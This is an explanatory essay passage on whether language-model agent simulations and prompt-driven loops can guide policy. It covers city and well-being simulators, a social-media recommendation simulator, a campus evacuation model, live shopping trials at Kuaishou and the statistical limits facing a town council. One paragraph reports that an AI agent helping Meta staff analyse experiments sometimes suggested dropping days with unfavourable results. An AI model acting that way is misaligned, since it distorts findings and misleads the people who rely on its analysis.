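Squaring the errors makes the gaps look larger than they are. The typical error for infections was about 10 with groups and 54 with hand-written rules. The model was useful only when it informed a simulation of the whole city. With 300 people, it did worse than simple rules.

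In a separate test, simulated changes in people's willingness to work moved in line with official figures in three of New York's five boroughs. Chopra and colleagues find this encouraging, but a planner would also need to know how the simulation did in the other two. They also warn that a model's training data may include information from after the simulated period. In both pandemic studies, the training data could have described the events the model was supposed to predict, which would be impossible for a new policy.

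Well-being is closer to what most planners want to improve. Bougie and Watanabe had 1,200 survey responses from Japan, which placed each person in one of five classes of well-being. They created simulated people with matching profiles, let them live in a virtual city for three weeks, and gave them the same questions. The measure was macro F1. For each class,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the people assigned to a class who belong there, and R is the share of the people who belong there that the method finds. Macro F1 is the average over the five classes.

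CitySim scored 0.36, compared with 0.19 to 0.28 for five other simulators and 0.45 for gradient boosting. If the classes were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.20, so some of the simulators may have done no better than chance. Gradient boosting had the advantage of learning from the survey data, but a council with such data would do better to use this simpler method, at least to estimate how people are doing now.

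Bougie and Watanabe also had GPT-4o judge which simulated routines seemed most human. They acknowledge that a model may favour text in its own style, and a related model, GPT-4o-mini, played the residents, so the survey comparison is stronger evidence.

None of these tests shows that a simulation can predict the effect of a policy change. Field experiments offer a better test because they measure the effect of changing one thing in a real setting. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an automated attempt to predict the conclusions of such experiments, and notes that most earlier comparisons used laboratory experiments.

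### Simulations close to real decisions

*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used simulated social media users to improve a platform's recommendations. A bandit algorithm, rather than a prompt loop, repeatedly chose which post to show to which user. It learned to predict the reward and added a bonus to that prediction for options it knew little about. The simulated users came from a small Qwen model trained on real Twitter data. Training raised the model's accuracy at predicting users' actions from 60.6 to 65.6 per cent.

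One goal was to get people with opposing views on abortion law to interact without becoming hostile. The share of interactions between opponents rose from 4 to 56 per cent, and the toxicity score fell from 0.056 to 0.039. In another experiment, the algorithm controlled how widely posts spread, and misinformation fell from 40 to 24 per cent.

The abortion experiment also had a side effect that Huang and colleagues do not discuss. The average opinion moved from 0.01 to 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive numbers mean support for anti-abortion legislation. The reward counted disagreement, engagement and toxicity, so it did not penalise shifting opinion in one direction. A real platform would want to know about this shift before using the policy. All the results come from the simulator, so real users might not show the shift or the improvements.

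A simulation was useful for emergency planning at a US university even though it could not forecast an emergency. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with the university's emergency team. The first simulation, of rumours spreading online, failed to convince the team because nobody could check it against real messages. The researchers then simulated a stadium evacuation during the graduation ceremony, which they could observe every year.

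The final version had about 13,000 agents. GPT-4.1 generated their actions and messages to each other, and ordinary rules controlled how they moved. In a severe-weather scenario, opening an unused exit reduced the time to evacuate 80 per cent of the crowd by 23.0 per cent. Moving the volunteer coordinators, one of the team's first ideas, made little difference.

The university adopted two of the three resulting proposals, which were to train coordinators for localised threats and to use different procedures for different emergencies. The third, an extra exit, went to a feasibility review. Nobody has tested any of the three in a real evacuation. The team also used recordings of the simulation to show volunteers where crowds might form.

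An earlier version shows the risk of relying on such recordings. Its 3,000 agents were all students or coordinators, and the team used it for training before the 2025 ceremony. At the ceremony, Li and colleagues saw that more than half of the people there were family and friends, and that students looking for their relatives caused the worst congestion. More simulated runs would not have revealed either fact, because the simulation included no family or friends.

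### Trials with real shoppers and viewers

The closest match to a prompt-based loop on real people comes from online shopping. In *A/B Agent*, Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.1, with fixed weights, to revise how the Chinese video platform Kuaishou recommends products. The model started from a library of past experiments, proposed a strategy, received the sales results and then proposed the next. Each of the five rounds used 10 per cent of live traffic, with a control group of equal size. Human experts could stop a strategy that put the system at risk, but they did not edit the strategies.

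| Strategy | Tuning time | Change in sales | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, round 1 | 1 day | +1.1% | −3.4 to 5.6 |
| Model, round 2 | 1 day | +2.6% | 0.2 to 4.9 |
| Model, round 3 | 2 days | +2.9% | 0.4 to 5.4 |
| Model, round 4 | 2 days | +3.3% | 1.4 to 5.1 |
| Model, round 5 | 2 days | +4.8% | 2.4 to 7.3 |
| Human experts, after 10 rounds | 14 days | +2.7% | −0.2 to 5.6 |

The final strategy very probably raised sales, but it is less clear that the model learned from the results or did better than the experts. If the reported margins are 95 per cent intervals with independent errors, round 5 beat round 1 by 3.7 ± 5.1 points and the experts by 2.2 ± 3.8 points, so both differences could be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues do not report the number of shoppers.

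The sales figure also covers only the part of the app that the model changed. Sales on the whole platform rose by 0.2 per cent, with an interval from −0.4 to 0.8, so some of the purchases may have moved from elsewhere in the app. None of the measures showed whether shoppers were happier with what they bought. The trial shows that a prompt loop can run on real people and probably raise a commercial score, but not that it can improve their lives.

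Evidence from messages is harder to interpret. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) collects results from several companies whose notifications were written by language models. Click rates rose by between 1 and 14.5 per cent, and rose most where the old templates were crudest. But the companies often changed other parts of their systems at the same time, so the new wording may not explain the whole increase.

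Two advertising studies used clicks from real people to update a model's weights and improve its writing. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports higher click rates in a large randomised trial, and *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an increase on a shopping platform. These studies show that a model can learn from real people's responses, though not that it can learn as much from a list of results in its prompt.

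### Why a council would find it harder

Kuaishou could run five trials in eight days because shoppers respond within hours. The planner in the tax simulation set taxes about 23 times. A real government making one reform a year would need about 23 years to do the same.

A council also has far fewer people to test on. Suppose comfort ratings vary between households with a standard deviation σ of 20 points, and the council wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of δ points between two equal groups. With the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms, each group needs about

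n = 2 · (2.8σ/δ)²

households. That is about 700 per group for a difference of 3 points and 6,300 for 1 point. If the policy applies to the whole town, there is no control group at all, and a mild winter can look like a successful subsidy.

When the results are unclear, a model may help its users find a flattering answer. Meta uses a language-model agent to help employees analyse experiments. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) report in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that the agent sometimes suggested dropping days with unfavourable results. With the agent, each extra comparison also takes almost no effort. If a policy has no effect, 20 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one apparent success. Daley and colleagues recommend basing decisions on measures, success criteria and a duration chosen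 before the experiment starts.

Failed trials also do more harm in a town than on an online platform. In round 2 of the Kuaishou trial, sales rose but all four measures meant to protect the rest of the platform fell slightly, perhaps by chance. The company could replace the strategy the next day. If a trial in a town takes away a family's heating subsidy in January, restoring it later doesn't undo the cold they have already lived through.

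Some requirements may not be in the data. Kong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Social Impact*, describe this problem from their work in public health and security, where staff often know about social norms or political limits that nobody has written down. They propose that a language model turn this knowledge into formal goals and constraints, test these in simulation, and offer officials a few plans to choose from. This leaves the final decision with people who can spot a missing constraint, although they will see only the shortlisted plans.

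### Simulation as a first filter

A simulation can rule out bad policies quickly without harming anyone, whereas Huang and colleagues point out that a live trial reveals a problem only after it has affected real users. Even an inaccurate simulation can be a useful filter. If simulated and real results follow bell curves with a correlation of r, the candidate that does best out of K in the simulation will on average be r · κ standard deviations better than the average candidate with real people, where κ is the number from the winner's-curse formula (1.77 for 16 candidates).

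The Kuaishou study suggests that r might be about 0.67 for a test that rates strategies without trying them. That was the correlation between a language model's overall ratings and the live results. With that r, the best-rated of 16 strategies would be about 1.2 standard deviations better than average, two-thirds of the gain from a perfect test. But the correlation may be lower after a loop has adapted strategies to the test for hundreds of rounds, because the loop tends to select strategies that the test overrates.

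A small lead in a simulated ranking is weaker evidence that a policy is really better than a large one. Suppose the simulator's error for each policy has a standard deviation of 5 points, the errors are independent, and nothing else is known about the policies. If one policy leads another by 20 points in the simulation, the probability that it is better in reality is over 99 per cent. If it leads by 2 points, the probability is 61 per cent. A council could therefore reject the policies that do very badly, but should not adopt the winner just because it came first.

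*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which Gemini helps improve YouTube's recommendation model. One agent proposes changes and tests them on stored data, and a second agent chooses which ones to try on real viewers, whose responses take days or weeks to measure. Both agents read a shared journal with the results of both kinds of test, so the first can avoid changes that resemble past ones that did well on stored data but failed with viewers. YouTube has launched several of the resulting improvements.

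A council could keep a similar journal, with each policy's simulated score next to its result in the town. After a dozen policies, it could roughly estimate r for its own simulator, but at one policy a year that would take twelve years.
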